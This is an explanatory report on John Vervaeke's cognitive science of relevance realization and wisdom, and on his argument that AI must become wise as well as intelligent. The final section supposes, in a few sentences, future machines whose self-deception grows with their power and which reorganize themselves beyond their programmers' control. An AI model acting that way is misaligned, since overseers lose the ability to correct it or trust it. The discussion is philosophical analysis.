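# John Vervaeke's Cognitive Science of Wisdom and Its Application to AI

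## What is relevance realization?

John Vervaeke is a cognitive scientist who teaches in the University of Toronto's psychology department and directs the university's cognitive science program (University of Toronto profile page, *John Vervaeke*). Many people know him from his YouTube lecture series, *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*. In *Relevance, Meaning and the Cognitive Science of Wisdom* (2013), a chapter in a Springer volume on wisdom, Vervaeke and his colleague Leonardo Ferraro explain wisdom as an improvement of one basic capacity, which they call relevance realization. This is the continual process by which an agent picks out what matters in a situation and ignores the rest. Since 2023 Vervaeke has drawn on the same theory to argue that the people building AI must make it wise as well as intelligent.

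People pick out what matters all day without noticing, which can make it seem too easy to need a theory. The case for one starts with what happened when researchers tried to write down, step by step, how people solve problems.

### Too many paths

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, described a problem as having four parts: an initial state, a goal state, a set of operators (the moves that turn one state into another), and constraints on when the solver may use them. Solving the problem means finding a path from the initial state to the goal state. This description is precise enough to program, but difficulties arise almost immediately.

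Suppose a solver has 30 options at each step and needs 60 steps, which are roughly the numbers in a chess game. The number of possible paths is 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88. A machine that checked a billion billion paths every second would need about 4 × 10^70 seconds to check them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Faster hardware barely helps, because every extra step multiplies the number of paths by 30. A machine a thousand times faster could search only about two steps further ahead. Researchers call this growth combinatorial explosion.

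Good chess players instead consider only a few moves, and nearly all the others never occur to them. Vervaeke and Ferraro conclude that much of problem solving happens before the search begins, when the solver decides what the problem is and which features matter. This report calls that step problem framing. A good frame shrinks the space to something a finite mind can search, but the solver rejects most of the options without examining them and may miss good ones.

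Heuristics are rules of thumb that work well enough most of the time. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), a paper Vervaeke co-wrote, argues that they depend on relevance realization and so do not explain it. A rule of thumb helps only someone who has already recognized that it fits the situation, and who already has a goal and a set of options in view. All of this requires a sense of what is relevant. Only then can a heuristic shorten the search.

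### Ill-defined problems and the frame problem

Chess has rules, but most problems outside of games are ill-defined, meaning that the solver doesn't know some or all of the four parts in advance. Vervaeke and Ferraro use their own task, writing a good chapter for a scholarly book, as an example. The initial state is a blank page. The goal is "a good chapter", but good chapters have no common feature that a writer could aim for. The constraints are clear enough (don't plagiarize, keep to the word limit), but they don't help the writer find a first sentence. The writer has to turn a vague intention into a definite problem, which again means selecting a few considerations from an enormous number.

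Acting makes it harder to work out what is relevant, because every action has side effects. Vervaeke and Ferraro take this point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued in 1984 that anything deserving the name of an agent has to consider them. In a lecture transcribed on the website Petersonsphere, Vervaeke tells the accompanying story of a robot that needs a battery. The battery is on a wagon with a bomb, so when the robot pulls the wagon, the bomb comes along too. The robot was wrong to ignore side effects, but a robot that checks all of them never gets moving, since pulling a wagon also turns the wheels, shifts the wagon's shadow, stirs the air and so on without end. Telling the robot to sort the consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones first doesn't help, because it would have to examine each one to sort it.

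This is a version of the frame problem, a name used for two problems. For early AI researchers, it was the technical problem of how to describe in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. In a symposium talk, *The Crossroads of Predictive Processing and Relevance Realization*, Vervaeke follows the AI researcher Murray Shanahan in regarding that problem as largely solved. The philosophical problem, which remains, is how a limited agent manages to ignore nearly everything and still, much of the time, attend to the right things.

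### Two puzzles

Frames can also be wrong, and puzzles show this well. A chessboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes, each the size of two adjoining squares, can cover it exactly. If you cut off two diagonally opposite corner squares, 62 squares remain. Can 31 dominoes cover them without overlapping or hanging over the edge?

The arithmetic looks fine, since 31 × 2 = 62, so people start laying out dominoes. Every layout fails. After a while they suspect the task is impossible, but they can't prove it, because their failures don't rule out the layouts they haven't tried.

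The proof is short once the solver thinks about colour. Adjacent squares always differ in colour, so each domino covers one black square and one white square, and thirty-one dominoes cover 31 of each. But diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, which the dominoes can't cover.

The solver reframes the problem by noticing the colours. They were visible from the start, so the solver learned nothing new about the board, but different facts now seemed relevant. Instead of searching hopelessly through layouts, the solver could count two colours. Vervaeke and Ferraro treat insight in general as a change in how a person frames a problem that brings a solution within reach.

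The nine-dot problem is more famous, and it is the puzzle people have in mind when they say "think outside the box." Three rows of three dots form a square, and the task is to connect all nine with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Most people keep their lines inside the square, where no solution exists. One solution runs along the top row and past its end, turns back diagonally through two dots to a point below the left-hand column, goes straight up that column, and finishes on the diagonal through the centre.

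Vervaeke and Ferraro cite a 1981 study in which the psychologists Weisberg and Alba told participants to go outside the box to solve the nine-dot problem, and found that the hint hardly helped. Weisberg and Alba went on to question whether insight exists at all. Vervaeke and Ferraro instead conclude that people can't reframe a problem on command, any more than they can be witty on command. The result fits their theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Going outside the square allows many more possible lines, and a person who takes the hint still has to find the right four.

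### Why there is no theory of relevance

Vervaeke and Ferraro argue that science can't define relevance. Scientists generalize about classes of things that share stable features, which is why there is a chemistry of gold but no science of things that happen on Tuesdays (the example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor). Relevant things don't share stable features either. For example, the colour of the squares is decisive in the domino puzzle but irrelevant to someone carrying the board upstairs.

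A fact's relevance can also change while the fact stays the same. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026), which applies the theory to software for reading large collections of documents, gives an example from Bram Stoker's *Dracula*. A newspaper reports that an unknown corpse was found lashed to the helm of a ship. The report means little to a reader counting the vampire's victims until they reach the last entry in the ship's log, where the captain plans to tie his own hands to the wheel.

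According to Vervaeke and Ferraro, science can have a theory of how relevance is realized, and they model it on Darwin's theory of natural selection. No trait makes an animal fit everywhere. A great white shark is well adapted to the sea but would die within minutes in the Sahara. Biologists therefore explain fitness through natural selection, a single process that keeps producing fit organisms of very different kinds as environments change, rather than through a list of traits. Similarly, what counts as relevant changes from moment to moment, while the process that determines it stays the same. This is also why Vervaeke says that relevance is a relation between objects and the mind, rather than a property of either, just as fitness is a relation between the shark and the sea. He coined the word "transjective" for this kind of relation.

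The analogy between relevance and fitness holds up to a point. Biologists can measure fitness by counting offspring, without knowing which traits produced it. Relevance has no agreed measure of this kind. The obvious candidate, success in reaching a goal, presupposes that the agent found the goal worth pursuing, which is part of what the theory is meant to explain.

To avoid this kind of circularity, Vervaeke argues in the lecture with the robot that an explanation of relevance must not already depend on relevance. Mental representations can't provide that explanation, because forming one requires selecting which properties are relevant. To think of an object as a marker pen, a person selects a few of its countless properties, and would select others to think of it as a weapon. An explanation has to start with lower-level processes that involve no understanding of what matters.

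### Opponent processing

*Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards, 2012) proposed such a mechanism. Timothy Lillicrap, a former student of Vervaeke's who became a leading AI researcher, pointed out that AI engineers were already using several of the strategies the paper needed. The paper examined how an organism uses its limited energy, time and attention. The organism has to balance efficiency against resiliency, because pursuing only one would soon get it into trouble. Efficiency means getting the most out of the resources it uses, while resiliency means keeping enough in reserve, and enough variety, to cope with surprises.

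Their solution is opponent processing, in which two processes with opposed tendencies regulate each other. For example, one branch of the autonomic nervous system speeds up the heart and readies the body for action, while the other slows the heart and favours rest. The level of arousal comes from the interaction between the two branches, not from either one alone, and it keeps changing. An animal stuck at medium arousal could neither sleep properly nor escape a predator.

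Vervaeke goes through the paper's opposed pairs in a later lecture, transcribed as Petersonsphere's *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*.

Compression works against particularization. A scientist who draws a line of best fit through scattered data points is compressing. The line may not touch a single point, but it captures what is constant across them and so allows predictions about new cases. Particularization, a term Vervaeke and his coauthors coined, stays closer to the data and picks up what is specific to the situation. Vervaeke compares a hand, which is useful for almost everything but bad at driving nails, with a hammer, which drives nails well but is of little use otherwise. Compression promotes efficiency, while particularization promotes resiliency. Vervaeke and his coauthors call the shifting balance between them cognitive scope.

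Exploiting a known resource competes with exploring for a better one. An animal that keeps feeding at one bush uses little energy, but the berries dwindle and it misses whatever is growing elsewhere. Leaving takes more energy and is worthwhile only if the next bush is better. Vervaeke and his colleagues call this balance cognitive tempering. They suggested building it by setting temporal-difference learning, which adjusts predictions of reward as new evidence arrives, against inhibition of return, the tendency of attention to avoid places it has just visited.

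Cognitive prioritization is the balance between focusing, where the agent puts most of its resources into one process, and diversifying, where it spreads them across several as a hedge. It governs how much weight the other balances get.

At any moment, an agent sits somewhere on each of these scales, and relevance realization is its constant movement along them. Vervaeke says the pairs are examples and there are probably more. He also thinks they work much like evolution, in which organisms vary and selection removes most of the variants. As an animal repeatedly senses and moves, particularizing produces differences and compression discards most of them. Attention works the same way. During a lecture, a listener's mind wanders to dinner, the speaker's accent or the time. The effort to concentrate removes most of these thoughts, but occasionally one is useful.

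Vervaeke argues that two processes with opposite biases can do better than one because they correct each other. He says this gets them past the limitation described by the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that any method that beats the average on some problems must do worse than average on others. His claim is a little too strong, because the theorem also applies to the pair as a single larger method. Averaged over all possible problems, the pair gains nothing. It can still gain a lot in the world animals live in, where some things hold steady and others change, and that is probably all the theory requires.

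It is harder to explain what shifts the balance in the right direction. Presumably results do, as the organism acts and the balance shifts according to whether things go well or badly. But things go well or badly only relative to a goal, and Jaeger and colleagues concede that the 2012 account takes an agent with goals for granted. They try to find the source of those goals in the way living things maintain themselves, an argument that bears on whether a computer could realize relevance at all. Vervaeke himself claims only "the beginnings of a solution". *What active inference still can't do* (2025), a critique of a rival theory on which the brain works by reducing errors in its own predictions, concludes that no framework in cognitive science has yet solved the problem of relevance. Opponent processing is best read as a credible sketch of the kind of mechanism that could solve it.

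### Dimensions of relevance and kinds of knowing

Vervaeke and Ferraro distinguish three dimensions of relevance. Co-relevance is how pieces of information belong together, as the words of a sentence do. Importance is how information bears on a person's own goals; a coherent sentence about train times has no importance for someone who isn't travelling. Transcendence is mattering to others and belonging to something beyond oneself. People need this too, and Vervaeke and Ferraro point to loneliness as what they feel when it is missing. They also insist that realizing relevance is never purely intellectual. It directs attention, but it also involves judging what is valuable and committing effort to it, so it always depends partly on what a person cares about.

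Different patterns of relevance give rise to different kinds of knowledge. Procedural knowledge, or knowing how, comes from patterns in events that show a person how to intervene. Propositional knowledge, or knowing that something is the case, comes from patterns that hold across many such events and yield general facts. Perspectival knowledge is knowing what it is like to be in a particular situation and role, where some facts stand out more than others.

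New parents acquire these at different speeds. They can read in an afternoon that a newborn needs feeding every few hours, but learning how to settle a crying baby takes weeks of practice. They can't learn from reading what it is like to be responsible for the baby at three in the morning.

Vervaeke later added participatory knowing. The 2013 chapter had placed participation under perspectival knowledge, but the titles of his talks in the University of Toronto's *Curriculum Vitae of John Vervaeke* show that he was treating the two as separate by 2019. He connects participatory knowing with the fit between an agent and its arena, the part of the surroundings that the agent's task makes relevant. The agent and arena shape each other. For example, a new parent hears a faint cry through two closed doors and starts noticing the sharp corners in the house. In Vervaeke's view, the other kinds of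 knowing all depend on participatory knowing.

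## How does Vervaeke explain foolishness, rationality and wisdom?

People can give a friend good advice about marriage and still handle their own marriage badly. The psychologist Ursula Staudinger and her colleagues used this contrast to separate general wisdom, an observer's insight into life, from personal wisdom, which comes from a person's own experience. Vervaeke and Ferraro argue that only personal wisdom should be called wisdom. Advising a friend takes a good theory of marriage, but a husband or wife usually has the facts already and has to start caring about them in the right way, which may mean seeing both the marriage and themselves differently.

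Vervaeke and Ferraro therefore ask how people become wise, whereas earlier psychologists had mostly listed the features of wise people. Ancient philosophers described both foolishness and a flourishing life, and taught practices meant to lead from one to the other. Vervaeke and Ferraro try to do the same with modern psychology, starting with foolishness.

### How a mind traps itself

Vervaeke's account of foolishness comes from the psychologist David Perkins, who compares the brain to a pile of sand. Sand falling onto one spot forms a cone, and the cone's slopes guide new grains so that it keeps its shape. When the pile grows too tall for its base, an avalanche spreads the sand out, and a new cone forms on the wider base. This pattern of building up, collapsing and reorganizing without outside direction is called self-organizing criticality.

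Perkins thinks people make most of their decisions this way. Brain activity settles into a stable loop, new input disturbs it, and after a short period of instability a different loop takes over. This could explain how a hockey player switches from attack to defence faster than she could decide to. Vervaeke and Ferraro cite evidence that the brain reorganizes itself like this at many scales. They also claim that this is how the brain carries out relevance realization, but the only source they cite for that is their own unpublished manuscript.

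According to Perkins, the loops that make people adaptable also make them foolish. A loop reinforces itself whether or not it helps the person, so a harmful loop can be as hard to break as a useful one. Vervaeke and Ferraro call this parasitic processing and give depression as an example.

Suppose a man fails to get a job and decides that he is useless, when the employer had two hundred applicants. Psychologists call a skewed habit of explaining events an attributional bias. Believing he is useless lowers his mood. People remember things more easily in conditions similar to those in which they learned them, so his low mood brings back other failures. Because these come to mind easily, he concludes that he usually fails. He prepares half-heartedly for the next interview and it goes badly, which he takes as more evidence that he is useless. If a friend tells him about the two hundred applicants,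 he assumes the friend is being kind. He could be very intelligent and still be caught in this loop.

The sandpile model explains how such a pattern might break up better than it explains why the pattern lasts. A sandpile that grows too steep collapses by itself, but depression can go on for years, and Vervaeke and Ferraro don't explain why the brain's usual reorganization fails to end it. Their argument doesn't depend on the sandpile, though, because it requires only that attention, memory and behaviour reinforce one another.

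They conclude that foolishness and wisdom lie on a single continuum, because the same machinery produces both. A parasitic loop organizes and maintains itself, so they also conclude that a person probably needs something equally self-sustaining to counteract it, such as a set of habits that strengthen each other, and that one more fact won't be enough.

### Does intelligence make people rational?

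Keith Stanovich, another Toronto psychologist, has spent much of his career arguing that intelligent people are often foolish, which suggests that intelligence is not enough to break these loops. In one well-known question from this research, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the total would be £1.20. The answer is 5 pence. Stanovich and West note in *What intelligence tests miss* (2014) that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, even though the arithmetic is easy.

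They put the correlation between intelligence and various tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning at about .20 to .35. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so intelligence accounts for only 4% to 12% of the variation in these tests. In the seven studies of *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), they found that many biases had no correlation with cognitive ability.

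Myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it suits one's own side, is the clearest case. In one experiment, Stanovich and West told Americans about a German car that was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other participants read that the car was a Ford Explorer and that Germany was considering a ban, and only 51% of them supported it. The more intelligent participants were just as biased as the rest.

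Vervaeke and Ferraro conclude that intelligence is "largely not predictive" of rational behaviour. Later evidence suggests this is too strong. Many of Stanovich's participants were university students, who differ less in intelligence than the general population does, and a narrow range tends to shrink correlations. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 people with a wide range of ability. They gave each person several tests of rationality and several of intelligence, then estimated what the tests of each kind had in common, which removes much of the measurement error. Rationality and general intelligence correlated at .54, so each accounted for about 29% of the variation in the other.

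Scores on Stanovich's own three-hour rationality test correlated even more strongly, at .695, with a few short verbal tests, according to a *Book Review* of *The Rationality Quotient*, the book that presented the test. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, describes a study of 1,570 twins by the psychologist Timothy Bates. Bates found that questions like the bat-and-ball problem measure the same general ability as vocabulary and number tests, and called them "a great little IQ test", although he used only a handful of them.

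Stanovich and his coauthors reasonably reply that reading comprehension also correlates with IQ at .6 to .7, and nobody thinks this makes dyslexia a useless concept, according to Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on The Rationality Quotient* (2017). Another result in the notes supports Vervaeke's account more directly. A questionnaire about active open-mindedness, the habit of looking for one's own biases and correcting them with explicit reasoning, predicted people's overall rationality scores better than their SAT results did. This evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because both the questionnaire answers and the SAT results were self-reported.

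Vervaeke's theory is consistent with the higher correlations. He thinks of rationality as something people do with their intelligence, so intelligent people should be somewhat more rational. The theory only requires that many of them fail to use their intelligence this way, and even a correlation of .7 is compatible with that. Myside bias also matters more to a theory of self-deception than arithmetic puzzles do, and Stanovich's original finding on myside bias still looks sound.

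### Applying intelligence to itself

An animal uses its intelligence to learn about the world. It can also notice patterns in how it learns and change them, which Vervaeke and Ferraro call learning to learn. They argue that rationality depends on this ability, because it would make no sense to hold a creature responsible for its thinking if it couldn't change how it thinks. So rationality, in Vervaeke's sense, is using intelligence to improve how one uses intelligence.

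They then define wisdom in the same way, as rationality applied to improving how one uses and develops rationality, in the service of a good life. Vervaeke (2012) had already said in a conference talk, *The Cognitive Science of Wisdom*, that intelligence isn't enough for rationality, and that he expected rationality to fall short of wisdom in a similar way.

Vervaeke and Ferraro think Stanovich's kind of rationality falls short because it concerns inference, and good inference doesn't help someone who has framed the problem badly. For example, the person laying dominoes on the cut-down chessboard can count perfectly and still fail to solve the problem. People therefore also need to be rational about framing, and each kind of rationality needs its own cognitive style, meaning a learned way of directing attention and effort.

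Active open-mindedness is the style that corrects inference. It would lead the man looking for a job to find out how often people with his qualifications get hired, instead of judging from the failures he remembers. Mindfulness, which here means trained awareness of how one is paying attention, corrects framing. During an interview, he might notice that he is scanning the interviewer's face for signs of boredom, and turn his attention back to the question. Vervaeke and Ferraro recommend meditation and contemplation because both train people to shift their attention.

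Each style makes up for a weakness in the other, because careful reasoning can be applied to the wrong problem and a fresh way of seeing things can be mistaken. Vervaeke and Ferraro compare the two styles with Aristotle's *sophia*, a grasp of general principles, and *phronesis*, good judgment in particular situations. In a later lecture, *Ep. 45 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke is less sure that the two pairs correspond so closely.

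The repeated step is elegant, but it is unclear why it stops at wisdom. People can presumably get better at being wise, which would seem to call for a further level. Vervaeke and Ferraro could answer that wisdom already includes improving itself. But a critic could say the same of rationality, and then wisdom would be a fuller kind of rationality instead of a new level above it. Stanovich had correlations to support his distinction between intelligence and rationality, but Vervaeke and Ferraro have no comparable data for their distinction between rationality and wisdom. Their argument depends heavily on their account of what coordinates the two styles.

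### Sophrosyne and the sage

The coordinating style is sophrosyne, a Greek virtue that translators usually render as temperance or moderation. Vervaeke dislikes both translations and explains the idea in the lecture with two honest people. Tom sees that he could gain by lying, feels a strong urge to do it, and restrains himself. Susan sees the same opportunity but feels no urge to lie. The Greeks called Tom's self-control *enkrateia*, and Vervaeke agrees with them that Susan is the more honest of the two. Most adults are like Susan when it comes to children's toys, since they know they could play with them but don't have to resist doing so.

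Sophrosyne changes what stands out to a person. They are drawn to the good and need less willpower because they have less temptation to resist.

Vervaeke and Ferraro think people develop it by "internalizing the sage", which means learning to see as a wiser person would. Followers of Epicurus, for example, used to imagine how he would judge their actions. Vervaeke and Ferraro compare the process to mental practice in sport. An athlete memorizes images of the coach performing a movement and adapts them to her own body, still picturing it from outside. She compares these images with what she actually does, then shifts to imagining the movement from within. After enough practice it becomes a habit. Similarly, someone who internalizes a sage first looks at their own thinking as the sage would, which exposes errors they'd otherwise miss, and then tries to look at the world that way too. In the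 lecture Vervaeke adds that this counteracts egocentrism, which can persist even after a person fixes their reasoning and framing.

### What wisdom is for

Avoiding foolishness doesn't guarantee a good life, which Vervaeke and Ferraro describe more fully with three conditions. The person finds their life satisfying, they and the people whose moral judgment they respect consider it morally decent, and it has meaning. The philosopher Susan Wolf explains meaning as a connection to something whose value doesn't depend on one's valuing it. A life can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, since a swindler may be very satisfied and a dutiful official may doubt that their efforts had any meaning.

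Vervaeke and Ferraro suggest that satisfaction, meaning and virtue all have to do with making and protecting selves. Satisfaction reflects a sense of being able to succeed in one's projects, meaning comes from connections to other people and the world, and virtue protects people and their communities. A wise person understands how these affect each other and notices, for instance, when the pursuit of success is damaging a friendship. Wisdom alone can't secure a good life, which also depends on health, money and politics.

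### What would test the theory?

Vervaeke and Ferraro predict that wise people will be more mindful than others, and that their mindfulness will go together with insight. One of their central predictions is that, among wise people, mindfulness and insight will also correlate with active open-mindedness, because each style has helped the other to develop.

A correlation like this would be weak evidence on its own. Education might improve both styles, and people who like to think well of themselves might score highly on both questionnaires. A trial can rule out such explanations by training people in one skill and measuring the effect on others. Noone and Hogan (2018), in *A randomised active-controlled trial to examine the effects of an online mindfulness intervention*, randomly assigned university students to mindfulness or sham meditation and asked them to complete 30 app-guided sessions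 over six weeks. Neither the students nor the researchers knew who was in which group. Advocates of teaching mindfulness at universities had claimed, with little evidence, that it improves critical thinking, and the trial tested that claim. A trial like this can test only part of the theory, because Vervaeke and Ferraro have in mind a much longer cultivation than six weeks with an app.

Their most distinctive prediction is about temptation. Tom and Susan behave identically, so researchers can't tell them apart by counting lies. Vervaeke and Ferraro propose giving people a task in which they must pass up an immediate reward for a better one later, while recording heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats. Researchers use it as a sign of self-regulation. Wise people should succeed more often, and their variability should stay high and steady while other people's is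 disturbed. Vervaeke and Ferraro would also track what participants pay attention to and check whether it matches what each participant thinks a sage would notice. A result like that would be hard to explain as willpower, but they would first need an independent way to identify wise people.

The best-known method of measuring wisdom comes from the Berlin model of Staudinger and Paul Baltes, which defines wisdom as expert knowledge about the conduct and meaning of life. Participants think aloud about a problem, such as a phone call from a friend who has decided to commit suicide. Trained raters score their answers for factual knowledge about life, knowledge of how to deal with it, attention to the context of a person's whole life, recognition that values differ, and handling of uncertainty.

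Staudinger and Baltes also ran the experiment that Vervaeke and Ferraro cite in support of internalizing the sage. Staudinger and Joos (2000) describe it in *Interactive Minds*. The participants were 244 adults aged 20 to 70, recruited as 122 pairs who already knew each other. They worked on problems of this kind under five conditions, and all gave their final answers individually.

| What participants did before answering | Quality of their answers |
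|---|---|
| Answered immediately (the standard procedure) | Lowest |
| Discussed the problem with their partner for 10 minutes | No better than the standard procedure |
| Thought alone for 10 minutes | Significantly below the two best conditions |
| Spent 10 minutes imagining what people whose advice they valued would say | One standard deviation above the standard procedure |
| Discussed it for 10 minutes, then thought alone for 5 | One standard deviation above the standard procedure |

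One standard deviation is a large gain. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the two best conditions did better than about 84% of those who answered immediately. People who imagined getting advice also did better than those who thought alone for the same ten minutes, which is a fairer comparison because some of the gain presumably came from having time to think. They did as well as people who had a real conversation and then reflected on it.

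But the participants consulted people they knew, not sages, and did so only once. Vervaeke and Ferraro cite later evidence from Staudinger that imagining a familiar person isn't enough when people reflect on their own lives, and that a trained stranger such as a psychotherapist helps more. The experiment also measured advice about other people's problems, which Vervaeke and Ferraro refuse to call wisdom. It supports the modest claim that taking another person's perspective improves judgment for a while. The large effect of a ten-minute exercise fits the growing body of research on how situation and culture affect wise thinking, reviewed by Grossmann (2023), at least as well as it fits a theory about lasting character.

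None of these studies tests the whole model. A full test would measure both styles and sophrosyne in the same people, and check whether sophrosyne predicts how closely the two styles go together.

Vervaeke's other main rival is Robert Sternberg, who defines wisdom as using tacit knowledge to balance one's own interests with those of other people and the wider world, for the common good. In the lecture, Vervaeke agrees that balance matters but thinks it anachronistic to assume that every wise person has aimed at the common good. He also complains that Sternberg says values guide the balancing without saying which values. This criticism is fair, but Vervaeke's own "virtue and meaning in life" isn't much more specific. The Berlin model is narrow, but it lets two raters score the same answer and compare their results.

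### Does the theory tell anyone how to become wise?

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that "get better at realizing relevance" is useless advice, like the hint in the nine-dot problem.

Vervaeke and Ferraro recommend three practices, so their theory gives more guidance than its definition of wisdom suggests. A person can study common biases and check a decision against them, learn to meditate, or ask what Socrates would make of their plans. All three practices are older than the theory, however, and anyone could recommend them without it. Vervaeke and Ferraro add the claim that the practices work best in combination, because each corrects a different kind of error. Researchers could test this by training some people in all three and others in only one.

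Choosing a sage is harder. A cult member also learns to see the world as the leader does, and may come to do so without effort. Vervaeke and Ferraro say their account can distinguish wise people from unwise ones, but it is unclear how a beginner would apply it without an agreed measure of relevance.

Vervaeke himself says in the lecture that the 2013 theory left out participatory knowing, and so couldn't explain how people go through experiences that change who they are. He says it also had no account of understanding, although nobody would call a person wise who didn't understand things deeply.

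Vervaeke begins to fill the first gap by turning to the philosopher Agnes Callard, who writes about how people acquire values they don't yet have. A good student in a music appreciation class wants to value music for its own sake, but a student who already did wouldn't need the class. Callard proposes that the student starts with a temporary reason, perhaps that she likes making herself do difficult things, and drops it once the music matters to her. Vervaeke thinks people come to love wisdom in much the same way. He admits he doesn't know which cognitive style would train this, or how it would fit with the other three.

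## Why does Vervaeke say AI must become wise as well as intelligent?

Vervaeke developed his theory of foolishness to explain people, but it applies to any agent that copes with the world by ignoring most of it. In April 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, he applied the theory to machines in a video essay, *AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take*. The publisher and editor Shawn Coyne told him the essay was important but too academic, and offered to help turn it into a book for general readers. In *NEW AI Book*, Vervaeke and Coyne announced *Mentoring the Machines* as a four-part series beginning that August. Coyne took the series title from Vervaeke's comparison of AI developers to parents.

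About ten months after the essay came out, Vervaeke went over its argument again on the YouTube channel Climbing Mount Sophia. He was talking with the philosopher D. C. Schindler and with Jonathan Pageau, an icon carver who writes about Christian symbolism. Vervaeke, in *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing*, an essay for *Humanum Review*, explains the view of self-deception behind it. Taken together, the argument runs like this:

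1. The processes that let an intelligent agent ignore almost everything also make it prone to deceive itself, because some of what it ignores will turn out to matter.
2. It can't get rid of this bias, because without it the agent couldn't act at all. It can only keep correcting it.
3. More intelligence doesn't guarantee the correction.
4. As people make machines more powerful, the machines' capacity for self-deception will therefore grow too, unless they also gain a capacity to correct themselves.
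5. An agent corrects itself thoroughly only if it cares about what is true, and it can care only if it has something of its own at stake.
6. A powerful machine that people could rely on would therefore have to be wise as well as intelligent.

The claim that self-deception grows with power is the weakest in Vervaeke's argument. He says self-deception will grow exponentially, but the evidence on people doesn't show that. More intelligent people are somewhat more rational on average and no more prone to myside bias. Vervaeke now says intelligence accounts for perhaps 30% of the variation in rationality, which is more than he and Ferraro allowed in 2013.

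It is easier to defend the weaker claim that each mistake can do more damage as machines become more capable, even if they make fewer mistakes, because people will trust them with more. A blind spot in a system that manages a hospital's drug orders could kill someone, whereas in a chess program it would only lose a game. Correction therefore matters more as machines improve, but this doesn't show that the machine has to correct itself.

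### What language models have and lack

Vervaeke calls language models very powerful and objects to people who treat them as mere tools. He notes that engineers no longer build such systems the way a carpenter builds a table, because the systems organize themselves during training. But he argues that their ability comes from people, who have already sorted what matters from what doesn't. This sorting is reflected in the words people put together, the way they arrange the internet and the answers they rate highly when training a model. In his view, a language model uses the results without doing any sorting of its own. He calls this a "pantomime" of intelligence and says it can't explain how a chimpanzee can be intelligent without language.

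This complicates his argument. If a language model doesn't realize relevance, it can't deceive itself in the way people do, so its errors need a different explanation. Vervaeke's is that the models make things up and don't care that they do. His warning about self-deception applies mainly to machines that someone might build later.

Vervaeke thinks a machine could, in principle, have real intelligence. For a long time only living things could fly, and early designers assumed that one mechanism had to provide both lift and propulsion, as a bird's wings do. Aeroplanes separate the two, and nobody would say they only simulate flight. But he thinks an intelligent machine would need the procedural, perspectival and participatory knowing that language models lack. On the podcast Into the Impossible, he predicts that the models will soon do a lot of initial diagnosis but won't be able to do the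 deepest kinds of psychotherapy, because they have no self and no world to live in.

He seems to rate the models more highly than he used to. In the discussion with Schindler and Pageau, he denied that they had general intelligence in any measurable sense. He said that a person's score on a maths test predicts their score on a reading test, but a model could excel on a law exam and still write a poor high-school philosophy essay. The example is now out of date, and the reasoning was doubtful anyway. Psychologists infer general intelligence from how scores vary together across many people, so one model's uneven results can't show that the model lacks it.

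In *What AI Can Never Be*, a lecture released in May 2025, Vervaeke accepts that the models have "forms of generalized intelligence", according to its published description. He still holds that they lack embodiment, caring and participatory knowing. Accepting their intelligence does little to weaken his position, because he never thought intelligence was enough.

### Choices instead of forecasts

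Vervaeke refuses to predict when wiser machines might arrive. He thought the 2023 forecasts of utopia or extinction within a year were silly because they extended a single curve, when the outcome depends on many variables. He talks instead about thresholds, points at which people have to choose what kind of machine to build.

One choice is whether to make machines rational, meaning able to correct themselves. This would require giving them some kind of reflective awareness and something to care about. Otherwise, people will release increasingly powerful imitations of intelligence that can't catch their own errors.

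Vervaeke thinks caring requires autopoiesis, the way a living thing continually produces and maintains itself. He compares a fire with a paramecium, a single-celled organism. Both organize themselves, but only the paramecium moves towards food and away from poison, so only it has needs. People must therefore choose whether to give machines bodies and needs. Doing so would be "wickedly expensive", he says, and would raise ethical questions. It would also make the alignment problem, getting AI to act in line with human values, worse by orders of magnitude.

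People would also have to decide whether to let the machines form a society. Any learner faces a trade-off between bias and variance, because one that is too rigid misses real patterns and one that is too flexible mistakes noise for patterns. Vervaeke cites this as a reason to build many machines, presumably because learners with different leanings can catch one another's errors. Following the philosopher Hegel, he thinks the machines would have to recognize each other as thinkers before they could develop shared standards for correction and so become cultural beings, as people are.

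Vervaeke expects financial losses to push companies towards self-correcting machines, because foolish ones will act unpredictably and lose investors millions. This seems optimistic. A company that loses money on a machine's mistakes will choose the cheapest way to reduce them, and human reviewers or a second program that checks the first should cost far less than artificial life. Pageau objects that competition for profit drives the whole enterprise and that warnings reach nobody. Vervaeke replies that people inside the companies are listening, though he won't name them, and he claims only "rational hope".

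### Why not give the machines good rules?

If people did build such machines, Vervaeke thinks they should not try to keep the machines safe by programming in rules for good behaviour. "Don't try and code into them rules and values," he says in the video essay, according to a viewer's notes on the blog New Savanna.

One of his reasons comes from the philosopher Harold Brown, who argued that a rule can't specify how to apply itself. The rule "be kind", for example, might require a parent to comfort a student who failed an exam, but require a teacher to explain honestly what went wrong. Separate rules for parents and teachers would need further rules for applying them, and so on without end. At some point a person has to use skill, rather than another rule, to see what the situation calls for.

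Vervaeke's other reason is that he doubts fixed rules would be enough for a machine that can remake itself. Programmers who rely on such rules assume that the machine won't reorganize itself in ways they can't control.

Vervaeke says that the only alternative to programming is mentoring, which is how people bring up children. But he also says that engineers no longer program these systems. Brown's argument is strong against a complete written code but much weaker against training, because a model that learns from thousands of examples of kindness may pick up something closer to the skill Brown describes than to a rule book.

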